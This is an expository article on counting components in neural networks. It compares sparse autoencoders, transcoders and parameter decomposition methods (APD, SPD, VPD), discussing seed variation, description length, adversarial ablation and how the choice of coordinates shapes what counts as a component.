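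In SAEs with more latents, broad latents often split into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE, it split into three latents, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

Splitting can be informative, but an SAE can also lower its active count by combining unrelated features. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one per colour and one per shape, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger SAE might have nine, one per combination, and the same square would activate only one.

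Learning combinations instead of separate features doesn't always require a larger dictionary. With two colours and two shapes, there are four separate features and four combinations. In *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, an SAE with four latents learns the combinations because each input then activates one latent instead of two. It would do so even if every later layer read colour and shape separately. According to the post, sparsity sometimes favours separate features. For example, if three colours and three shapes were present at once and every pair had its own latent, nine latents would be active instead of six.

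To find out what larger dictionaries add, Leask and colleagues moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. They compared the latents' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Adding a latent usually reduced the error if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Adding one with a closer match usually increased the error, because the SAE then represented the same information twice, but such a latent could replace its counterpart.

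Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 had no close match in the 768-latent SAE. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the rise in the larger SAE. The smaller SAE was therefore missing information, not just describing the same information more coarsely.

Leask and colleagues then tested whether the larger SAEs' latents have parts. They trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, to reconstruct the dictionary directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents from 2,304 more basic directions. It used an average of four of these for each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, split into directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the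 time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

Many of the 2,304 directions resembled latents in an ordinary SAE of about the same size, which supports the idea that larger SAEs partly recombine what smaller ones have. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the dictionary directions. It was also trained to be sparse, at a size its designers chose, so its directions may have parts of their own.

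Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete set whose units can't be broken down further. Their experiments covered two language models and did not include very large SAEs.

### The same data with a different seed

Even at a fixed size, an SAE's dictionary depends on the random seed used to set its initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed, keeping even the order of the data the same. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

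Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on a layer of a 160-million-parameter model, shared 42 percent of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent. On the smaller model, the share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew. With nine SAEs, each trained from a different seed, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight.

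Some of the unshared latents were easy to describe, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Someone who trained a single SAE could therefore miss interpretable features without knowing it. TopK SAEs varied more between seeds than those with a summed penalty, and SAEs with larger dictionaries varied more than those with smaller ones. Earlier researchers had found that over 90 percent of latents were shared between smaller SAEs with a summed penalty.

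Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation to the training objective, which has many local minima where training can stop. But different dictionaries can also be equally good. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle in a plane. Three latents pointing 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point, with at most two active at a time. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives another dictionary with the same error and, if the points are evenly spread, the same average activity. Every latent in one dictionary is 60 degrees from the nearest latent in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the two dictionaries share no latents by Paulo and Belrose's rule.

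Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that such cases are common. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that days of the week, temperatures and colours lie along curves or curved surfaces, and that moving the activations along them changed the model's output smoothly. Describing these curved shapes with straight directions would then naturally produce variation between seeds.

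The objective also favors SAEs that use more directions than a shape needs. In the circle example, representing the point midway between two of the three latents requires both, each with the value 1. If the dictionary also contains the three rotated latents, one of them points exactly at that point and can represent it alone. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves more generally that the standard objective favors extra directions within a subspace over a basis for it.

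One response is to count subspaces instead of directions, which would make the circle one component instead of three, six or more. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a method that divides a vision model's activations into subspaces, and reports that most of the concepts the method finds have more than one dimension.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds to see which latents vary. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

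Removing the stable latents, those that reappeared, damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number was meant to compensate for unstable latents firing less often. Descriptions of stable latents mentioned phrases more often, and word fragments less often, than descriptions of unstable latents did.

The unstable latents also occupied much the same subspace in every SAE, plausibly because different seeds led to different axes for the same subspace. But its effective dimension was about 60 percent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so knowing the subspace doesn't narrow down the individual directions very much.

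### Counting bits instead of latents

Description length puts a price on both the active count and the size of the dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine using an SAE to send activations to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each input, states which latents are active and what their values are. If $L_0$ of the $D$ latents are active and each value takes $B$ bits, the cost per input is at most about

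$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

For an SAE on GPT-2 with 65 of 25,000 latents active and 7 bits per value, the description length is 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens has only one active latent. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits, but their formula gives $7 + 1{,}999 = 2{,}006$. They seem to have multiplied the two numbers instead of adding them. The ordinary SAE still has the shortest description of the three, but its reconstruction is approximate, and the other two lose much less or nothing.

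The formula leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary because they become negligible when spread over enough inputs. How many inputs are enough depends on the dictionary. At 7 bits per number, describing one animal takes 17 bits with the animal dictionary and 350 with the attribute dictionary. But the animal dictionary contains 50,000 numbers and takes 350,000 bits to send, compared with 17,500 for the attribute dictionary. The attribute dictionary therefore gives the shorter total for about the first thousand mentions of animals, after which the animal dictionary gives the shorter total. With the dictionary of all token sequences, the bits saved on descriptions never make up for the bits needed to send it, because it has far more entries than anyone could have inputs.

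Minimizing description length can also discourage latents for combinations of features, which minimizing the number of active latents encourages. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10 percent of inputs. One SAE has a latent for each. Another has one latent for A alone, one for B alone and one for both together. The table shows how many bits it takes to state which latents are on, using the best code for each latent separately.

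| Inputs with both A and B | Latents | Average active count | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (independent) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1 percent (independent) | A alone, B alone, both | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8 percent | A, B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8 percent | A alone, B alone, both | 0.12 | 0.69 |

The active count favours the three latents in both cases. Description length seems a much more sensible measure, because it favours them only when A and B usually occur together.

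But the difference between the two dictionaries comes from encoding each latent separately. A code that accounted for how latents occur together would need 0.94 bits in the first case and 0.68 in the second with either dictionary, since both carry the same information. Ayonrinde and colleagues require separate encoding because people should be able to understand one latent without considering all the others. That is a good reason, but it concerns the reader rather than the network.

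The analyst also has to decide how much error is acceptable and whether to measure it in the activations or in the model's predictions. The acceptable error determines how precisely to state each value. The analyst can also arrange latents in a hierarchy, for example by sending "animal" first and "bird" only if there is an animal. The hierarchy always takes fewer bits than separate latents for birds and other animals, but it has a higher active count because both latents are on for birds. The invariance theorem doesn't limit the effect of these choices.

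Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes. SAEs with fewer active latents had latents resembling whole digits, and those with more had latents for small fragments. Strokes are a reasonable way to divide up digits, whereas counting active latents alone would have favoured the SAEs that memorised whole digits. The result doesn't settle whether description length works as well for language models, where nobody knows in advance which features the latents should represent.

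### SAEs on untrained networks

An SAE can find a sparse and readable description of a network that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs on trained Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with random weights. In one type of copy, each weight matrix kept its trained mean and variance.

To score a latent, a language model wrote a description of when it fires. The same model was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marks were correct. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. Standard measures of reconstruction were also similar in many settings. But in the smallest models, the trained versions scored noticeably better.

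A control that helps explain the result used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. The scores fell almost to chance. A random network normally receives the same vector for the same word, and some of that regularity remains in its activations. An SAE can therefore have a latent for a particular word, and the description of that latent can be accurate.

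The difference between trained and random networks was in the variety of tokens that activated each latent. Latents in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few. The scores did not reflect this because a latent for a single word is at least as easy to describe as a latent for an idea.

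A low active count and readable latents can both come from the sparsity of language, so they are weak evidence about how a network computes unless an untrained network does worse on the same test. SAEs on trained models may still find something the models learned.

### Two image models

The choice of components can also affect which of two networks looks more interpretable. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 people for experiments comparing two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a component and nine that didn't, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group, so guessing would be right half the time.

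Some participants saw images for neurons and others saw images for directions from a learned dictionary. The dictionary came from non-negative matrix factorisation, a method related to SAEs but older, which approximates activations as sums of non-negative directions.

| Components | ResNet50, percent correct | VGG16, percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| Dictionary directions | 85.1 | 81.5 |

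The difference between ResNet50 and VGG16 was statistically significant for dictionary directions but not for neurons. An earlier automated comparison based on neurons had ranked VGG16 higher. Colin and colleagues found that ResNet50's dictionary directions were spread over more neurons, so looking at neurons one at a time would miss more of its structure.

People were better at recognising a common pattern in images with the dictionary in both networks, but the test doesn't measure how many components a full account would need. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues learned ten directions from the 300 images that activated it most and tested only the one that was most often the strongest. The other nine may have been less coherent. They also tried to stop participants from relying on the type of object shown, but report only partial success.

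### Does a useful dictionary have to be unique?

Many researchers who accept these results still find SAEs useful. Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. A dictionary that works on new inputs may be enough for detecting a topic or changing a model's behaviour, even if another seed would have given a different one.

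Bhalla and colleagues argue that many disappointing results come from treating each latent as a complete concept. If several latents together describe a circle, changing just one moves the activation off the circle, and describing just one is misleading. Groups of latents might be stable and meaningful even when the individual latents aren't. Gerasimov and colleagues built more reproducible SAEs by collecting the latents that recurred across seeds, without a noticeable loss in reconstruction. A stable dictionary is therefore possible, though seeds could also agree because SAEs of the same design share a bias.

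Some readers of the Apollo Research post defended combined features such as "red square", arguing that an analyst can work out how the model uses "red" by adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle", and that it is useful to know the model represents both ideas, whatever units it uses. The post's defenders reply that the same argument applies to neurons, which describe the activations without error. This reply is stronger now that, on some tasks, circuits of neurons have been found to be about as small as circuits of SAE features. If an analyst has to study later layers to recombine the pieces, the information about how the model works comes from those layers.

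Changing a latent and checking the output can show that the latent matters, but changing a direction close to one the model uses would also affect the output. In the colour and shape example, an SAE could reconstruct the activations perfectly with one active latent and still not reveal whether later layers use colour and shape separately or together, because the activations are the same in both cases. Researchers can study the later computation with transcoders, which are networks that learn to predict a layer's output from its input, or by decomposing the weights.

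## Counting components in weight space

Whether a layer uses colour and shape separately or together depends on its weights, so some researchers look for components in the weights. A transcoder also models what a layer computes, but its sparse latents make it a different kind of function from the layer it replaces.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the weights of a network as one long vector and try to write it as a sum of vectors with the same number of entries. Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may belong to many neurons in several layers, but together they form a single vector. When a text has nothing to do with the sky, subtracting that vector from the weights shouldn't change the output. Braun and colleagues set three conditions for a good set of components.

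- **Faithfulness.** The components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality.** The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- **Simplicity.** Each component contains as little machinery as possible. Without this condition, the whole network could count as one component.

The absolute-value network has input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and 1. One way to split them is by neuron:

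$$(1, -1, 1, 1) = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, -1, 0, 1).$$

The first component is enough for positive inputs and the second for negative ones.

Many other pairs of vectors add up to the input weights (1, −1), but a strict ablation test rules them out. Suppose an analyst wants a piece $a$ that is unnecessary for negative inputs and a piece $b$ that is unnecessary for positive ones, where "unnecessary" means that shrinking the piece by any amount leaves the output the same. On a positive input, only the first neuron is on, so shrinking $b$ changes the output unless its first entry is zero. On a negative input, only the second neuron is on, so the second entry of $a$ must be zero. Since the pieces add up to (1, −1), they must be $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, -1)$, the input weights of the individual neurons. The analyst doesn't have to assume that neurons are special, because the ReLU determines which pieces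 pass the test.

### Estimating which components matter

Braun and colleagues introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) in January 2025. It adjusts a set of components to reduce three losses, one for each condition.

1. The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the sum of the components and the original weights.
2. For the minimality loss, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on a given input. It then runs the network with only the $k$ most important components and penalises any change in the output.
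3. The simplicity loss penalises the active components for having high rank. Rank only takes whole values, so APD uses a smoother substitute, the sum of the singular values raised to a power below 1.

The last two losses approximate a description length. If there are $C$ components and $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ that lies in weight matrix $l$, the cost of an input is

$$\sum_{c\ \text{active}}\Big(\log_2 C + \alpha\sum_l \text{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big).$$

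The first term is the number of bits needed to name a component, and $\alpha$ is the price of each unit of rank.

The number of components depends on $\alpha$. Suppose there are 1,024 components, so that naming one takes 10 bits, and two of them have rank one and are on equally often. Merging them saves 10 bits whenever both are on and adds $\alpha$ bits whenever only one is. With $\alpha = 5$, merging shortens the description if each is on for more than half of the time the other is on. With $\alpha = 45$, the threshold is 90 percent. At $\alpha = 0$ everything merges into one component, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit every component ends up with rank one.

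Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One was the toy model of superposition with five features and two dimensions. Its weight matrix has rank 2, so a singular value decomposition gives at most two components. APD found five, one for each feature. They pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11 percent too short.

The method was hard to use on larger networks. Every component took up as much memory as the whole network, the results depended on a good guess for $k$, and gradients can poorly predict what happens when a component is removed.

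### Random ablation of rank-one pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the large components with small pieces and the gradient estimates with actual ablations. Their method, SPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, from the layer's input and writes one direction, $u_c$, to its output. The number of pieces can exceed the rank of the matrix, which allows for superposition. Researchers can later group pieces into larger components that span several layers.

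A small extra network predicts each piece's causal importance on each input, a number $g$ between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the piece by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with $g = 1$ stays as it is, while a piece with $g = 0$ can shrink by any amount. Two losses penalise changes in the output, one when SPD ablates all the matrices together and one when it ablates them one at a time. Another loss penalises high values of $g$, and the fourth is APD's faithfulness loss. Together they push $g$ towards zero for every piece that the network can do without.

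Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey inserted a 2-by-2 identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, into the middle of the five-feature model to test whether SPD would use more pieces than necessary. A transcoder could keep describing such a layer with more and narrower latents. SPD had 20 pieces available and used two, the smallest number that can add up to a matrix of rank 2. APD failed on this model.

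APD and SPD gave different results on another toy model, which used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. Both split the input weights into 100 parts, one for each function. APD also split the output weights into about 100 components, but SPD split them into 50 pieces that tended to be on together, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey interpret as one component of rank 50. They believe APD's result was wrong because $k$ was badly chosen, and SPD's pieces did match the original weights more closely. But SPD's result also depended on the penalty on importance. When the penalty was too high, SPD split the output weights into roughly one piece per function, though the reconstruction was poorer.

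The 50 pieces didn't line up with any particular axes. When pieces are always on together, any other 50 with the same sum would work equally well. SPD can therefore identify the block that such pieces form without identifying directions inside it.

### Adversarial ablation

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that random ablation misses serious failures. When they trained with only random values of $r$, an optimiser could afterwards find values that made the network's output worse than random guessing, even though it could only shrink pieces that were supposedly unnecessary. Their method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), therefore also trains against values of $r$ that an optimiser picks to do as much damage as possible.

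They use an extreme example to explain why the test shouldn't always remove every unnecessary component. Someone could invent a separate component for each training text that reproduces the network's output on that text, then add one leftover component so that they all add up to the network's weights. Every text would then need only one component, but none of the components would have anything to do with how the network works. This decomposition passes if the test always removes all the unnecessary components at once, but fails if the test leaves some in, because they interfere with the one that is needed.

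The stricter test also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the network's behaviour on one text and another set explains its behaviour on a second, the network should behave correctly on both texts when it has both sets.

An adversary with complete freedom would make the test too strict, though. A network in superposition can contain many circuits that are idle at a given moment but still add a little noise. If 1,000 idle circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 at random, the noise mostly cancels and typically totals about 0.3 in magnitude. An adversary that removed only the negative contributions would leave a total of about 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same values of $r$ for every text in a batch, so that it can't exploit the noise in each text separately.

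VPD also changes what counts as simple. In the absolute-value network, the two input weights form a matrix with one column, so the whole matrix has rank one and can count as a single piece that is active for every non-zero input. Splitting it into neurons also leaves one piece active at a time, so the split is no simpler by rank or by number of active pieces.

VPD breaks such ties by penalising pieces that are often on. If a piece is fully important on $s$ inputs in a batch, the penalty is proportional to $s\log_2(1+s)$. For 100 inputs, half positive and half negative, this expression is about 666 for the single piece and 567 for the two neurons combined. Bushnaq and colleagues added the penalty after noticing that some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their activation was positive or negative. They justify its form by arguing that a frequently used piece must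 be specified more precisely, because errors in it affect more inputs.

The full objective has five terms: the adversarial and random reconstruction losses, the penalties on importance and frequency, and a penalty on any difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces. VPD treats this difference as an extra component that should never be necessary.

### What 205 active pieces can do

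Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the embeddings and decomposed the other 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 stayed in use. Of those in use, 3,709 were in the first layer and 848 in the second. On average, 205 pieces had an importance above zero at any one position in a text.

Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of at most 768, for a total of at most 18,432. If they are close to full rank, as trained weight matrices usually are, the 9,972 rank-one pieces in use can't add up to them, so pieces that VPD classes as unused must supply part of the sum. The 9,972 pieces are therefore those that ever matter much to the output, and rebuilding the weights may take more.

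The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different sets of pieces. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftover difference | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
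| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 205 pieces alone therefore give a model about as good as the original was after 12 percent of its training. This is a useful approximation, but it leaves out much of what the model learned late in training. Some of the 205 contribute very little, since dropping those with an importance of 0.1 or less raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

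The decomposition did much worse against a stronger adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. The divergence was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to choose its values, 3.8 with 80 steps, 25.3 with 160 and 40.2 with 320. By the usual definition, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would score at most 10.8. So partially removing some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces ruins the model, and the count of 205 holds only for a limited range of ablations.

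The ablation rule also makes a large difference for single predictions. After the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a circuit by removing everything outside it, and found one with 14 pieces that made the right prediction, but this circuit failed completely when an adversary could leave some of the other pieces partly in place. For the shorter text "< u", where the model also favours ">", an adversarial search produced a circuit of 162 pieces. They wrote when announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that such results cast some doubt on the faithfulness of other subnetworks.

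A piece may matter in an ablation test without doing anything sophisticated. Removing one piece in the last attention layer essentially destroyed the bracket prediction, but Bushnaq and colleagues think this piece mainly sets the typical size of the activations. Removing the other pieces in that layer's output matrix only lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.498.

### Three ways of counting

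Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder. A per-layer transcoder replaces a single MLP layer, while each latent of a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active units. Since the units differ, they counted in three ways:

- **Units per module.** This counts active latents for a transcoder and active pieces per weight matrix for VPD.
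- **Units per MLP output.** This allows for the two matrices that VPD uses in each MLP layer and for latents that write to several layers.
- **Active parameters.** This counts the numbers that make up all the active units.

In this model, a latent in a per-layer transcoder has 1,536 weights, 768 for reading and 768 for writing. A VPD piece in an MLP matrix has 3,840 weights, and each layer has two such matrices. If each matrix has as many pieces as the transcoder has latents, VPD uses five times as many parameters in each MLP layer.

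VPD did better by all three counts. That is better evidence than doing better by only one, because it shows that the result doesn't depend on a convenient choice of unit. But the comparison still favoured VPD because the test measured the model's final output, which VPD had been trained to reproduce, while the transcoders had been trained to reproduce each layer's activations.

When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output as well, VPD's clear lead disappeared. The results then depended on whether each transcoder received the original model's activations or activations that already contained errors from the transcoders in earlier layers. The table shows the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders and for VPD.

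| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The figure of 0.18 required 32 active latents per layer. With 16, it was about 0.23. Transcoders can beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for but do far worse under others. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors instead of copying what each layer does.

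VPD's stability is an advantage for anyone who wants an explanation to remain valid when other parts of the model change, but it doesn't show that VPD needs fewer components. Some of the stability may come from training on a wide range of partial ablations, and the comparison didn't include transcoders trained on a similar range.

### A stable number of unstable pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the VPD decomposition with half, twice and four times as many pieces, and each time between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed in use by the criterion for this test. With transcoders, by contrast, the number of latents used grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. The analyst therefore has much less influence over the count with VPD than with a transcoder or an SAE.

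The pieces varied much more between runs than their number did. For each piece in one run, Bushnaq and colleagues found the most similar piece in a run with a different random seed, then averaged these similarities. An average of 1 would mean that every piece had an exact counterpart.

| What they compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, writing directions | 0.48 |
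| VPD, whole pieces | 0.28 |
| VPD before training, whole pieces | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 |

The similarity of two pieces is the product of the similarities of their reading and writing directions, so it is lower than either one alone. The scores are far above those of untrained pieces, but a typical piece has no close counterpart in the other run. Transcoders trained in the usual way are much more consistent across runs.

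The low similarity also weakens one argument that VPD avoids feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues count a similarity above 0.5 between writing directions as a match. They report that only 2.7 percent of pieces in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57 percent of latents in a pair of transcoders. But the similarity between a VPD piece and its closest counterpart in a run with another seed averages only 0.48, so many pieces probably have no match at all. That would keep the number with several matches low whether or not VPD splits features. The flat number of pieces in use is stronger evidence that VPD avoids splitting.

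Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much consistency to expect, because a network may have a space of equally good decompositions. The number of pieces could then be a fact about the network even if no particular list of them was, just as a plane has two dimensions whichever axes we choose. The toy model with a block of 50 interchangeable pieces is an example.

### What kind of description should be short?

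An SAE gives a short description of a network's activations, and VPD gives a short description of the weights that matter on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they ultimately want a short description of the computation itself, meaning the nonlinear steps that turn an input into an output. They call the description length of the weights "merely a proxy measure" for this.

Two computations with the same number of active pieces can differ in how hard they are to explain, because pieces can interact. Ten active pieces that each drive separate neurons are fairly easy to explain one at a time. If all ten feed the same neurons, their contributions add up before the nonlinearity, so the effect of each depends on the other nine. VPD counts ten pieces in both cases. Preliminary results suggest that the interactions in the language model may be simpler than the worst case, but Bushnaq and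 colleagues don't consider these results definitive.

VPD's developers also have no reason to think that rank and frequency are the best measures of a piece's simplicity. Finding a principled, general measure remains an open problem, and they expect to revise the standard that defines "fewest pieces" in VPD.

### Writing the weights in other coordinates

None of the three papers works out systematically what happens to a decomposition when someone writes the same network in other coordinates, but most of the answer follows from short calculations. For linear changes it is encouraging. If $A$ and $B$ are invertible matrices, then

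$$A\,(uv^\top)\,B = (Au)(B^\top v)^\top.$$

A rank-one piece therefore remains a rank-one piece, and pieces that added up to $W$ now add up to $AWB$. If the change is a symmetry of the network, such as a rotation of the residual stream, removing a piece still has the same effect on the output. The number of active pieces stays at 205, though the rotation could change the number of active coordinates. A new training run might find a different decomposition after the rotation, because VPD uses a version of Adam, but the rotation can't make an existing decomposition better or worse.

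Unlike linear changes of coordinates, nonlinear ones can change whether pieces add up to the original neuron. Weight normalisation, for example, stores a neuron's weights as a length and a direction instead of a list of numbers. A neuron with weights (3, 4) has length 5 and an angle of about 53 degrees. In the ordinary coordinates, it is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 4). These pieces have lengths 3 and 4 and angles 0 and 90 degrees, so adding them in the new coordinates gives a length of 7 and an angle of 90 degrees. Setting a piece's angle to zero makes it point along the first axis instead of removing it.

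If an analyst may use any smooth coordinates, the faithfulness condition excludes almost nothing. In a space with two or more dimensions, a smooth change of coordinates can move any four different points to any four different positions. So for any two different weight settings other than zero and the original weights, however unrelated to the network, some smooth coordinates keep the zero vector at zero and make the two settings add up to the original weights.

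Even shifting the zero point in weight space changes what it means to remove a component. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Removing every component of that difference restores the working model from before fine-tuning, whereas removing every component of the full weights sets them all to zero. Both baselines are sensible for different questions, but the components a given output needs can depend on which baseline is used.

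Simplicity depends on a further choice, how to group the weights into matrices. The four numbers 1, 0, 0, 1 have rank 2 if one arranges them as

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and rank 1 if one writes them in a single row. Braun and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They would like a method that ignores changes to the parameterisation that leave the algorithm the same, but APD can assign a higher rank to a computation spread over two layers than to essentially the same computation in one.

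How the weights are grouped into matrices affects how many pieces VPD counts in attention. VPD treats the query weights of all six heads in a layer as one matrix, so a rank-one piece that spans all six heads counts as one. Bushnaq and colleagues found such a query piece in the second layer. Removing it greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, and no other query piece had a comparable effect, which is good evidence that the heads share a function. But an analyst who gave each head its own matrix would count the same weights as up to six pieces. An analyst who put queries, keys and values into a single matrix, as some software does, could count a query piece and a key piece with the same reading direction as one.

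### Does training single out these coordinates?

Braun and colleagues defend their choice of space by arguing that gradient descent "iteratively etches a neural network's mechanisms into its parameter vector", so it is natural to look for the mechanisms among vectors of the same kind. The trained weights are the starting weights plus the sum of all the training updates. If we describe the weights by lengths and angles instead, those values do not add up in this way unless the network is trained in those coordinates.

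The argument extends to rank. For a single token, the gradient for a weight matrix is the rank-one matrix $\delta x^\top$, where $x$ is the weight matrix's input and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. Plain gradient descent therefore changes the weight matrix only by adding rank-one matrices.

The argument is weaker for networks trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their language model with Adam, which rescales each entry of the summed gradient separately, so its updates are generally not sums of the tokens' rank-one matrices. Adam still adds its updates to the weights, so using it weakens the case for rank-one components more than the case for components that add up to the weights.

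Training also doesn't determine how to divide up the sum. Billions of tokens contributed to the weights, and nothing in the process sorts their contributions into 10,000 pieces. Braun and colleagues recognise that their method also assumes what they call parameter linearity. This means that if a network has distinct mechanisms, they add together in the weights, and the network can do without any combination of the inactive ones. In an online discussion of *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, one of the developers said that observations from a range of areas had suggested such linearity. It held approximately in the toy models, but whether it holds in large networks is an empirical question. VPD's failure against strong adversaries could mean that parameter linearity doesn't hold exactly, or that VPD hasn't yet found the right pieces.

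A defence based on training also has an odd consequence. Suppose two engineers end up with exactly the same weights, one after training in ordinary coordinates and the other after training with lengths and angles. By this defence, we should use different coordinates to find the mechanisms in each network, even though both networks perform the same computation step by step.

The way a finished network uses its weights provides a better reason. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and

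$$(P_1 + P_2)\,x = P_1x + P_2x.$$

Adding two pieces of the matrix adds their contributions to the layer's output, and a piece that is zero contributes nothing. This is true however the network was trained, but the same would not be true of lengths and angles. It justifies addition and the choice of zero within one matrix, but it doesn't settle whether queries, keys and values belong to one matrix or three, because all three multiply the same input.
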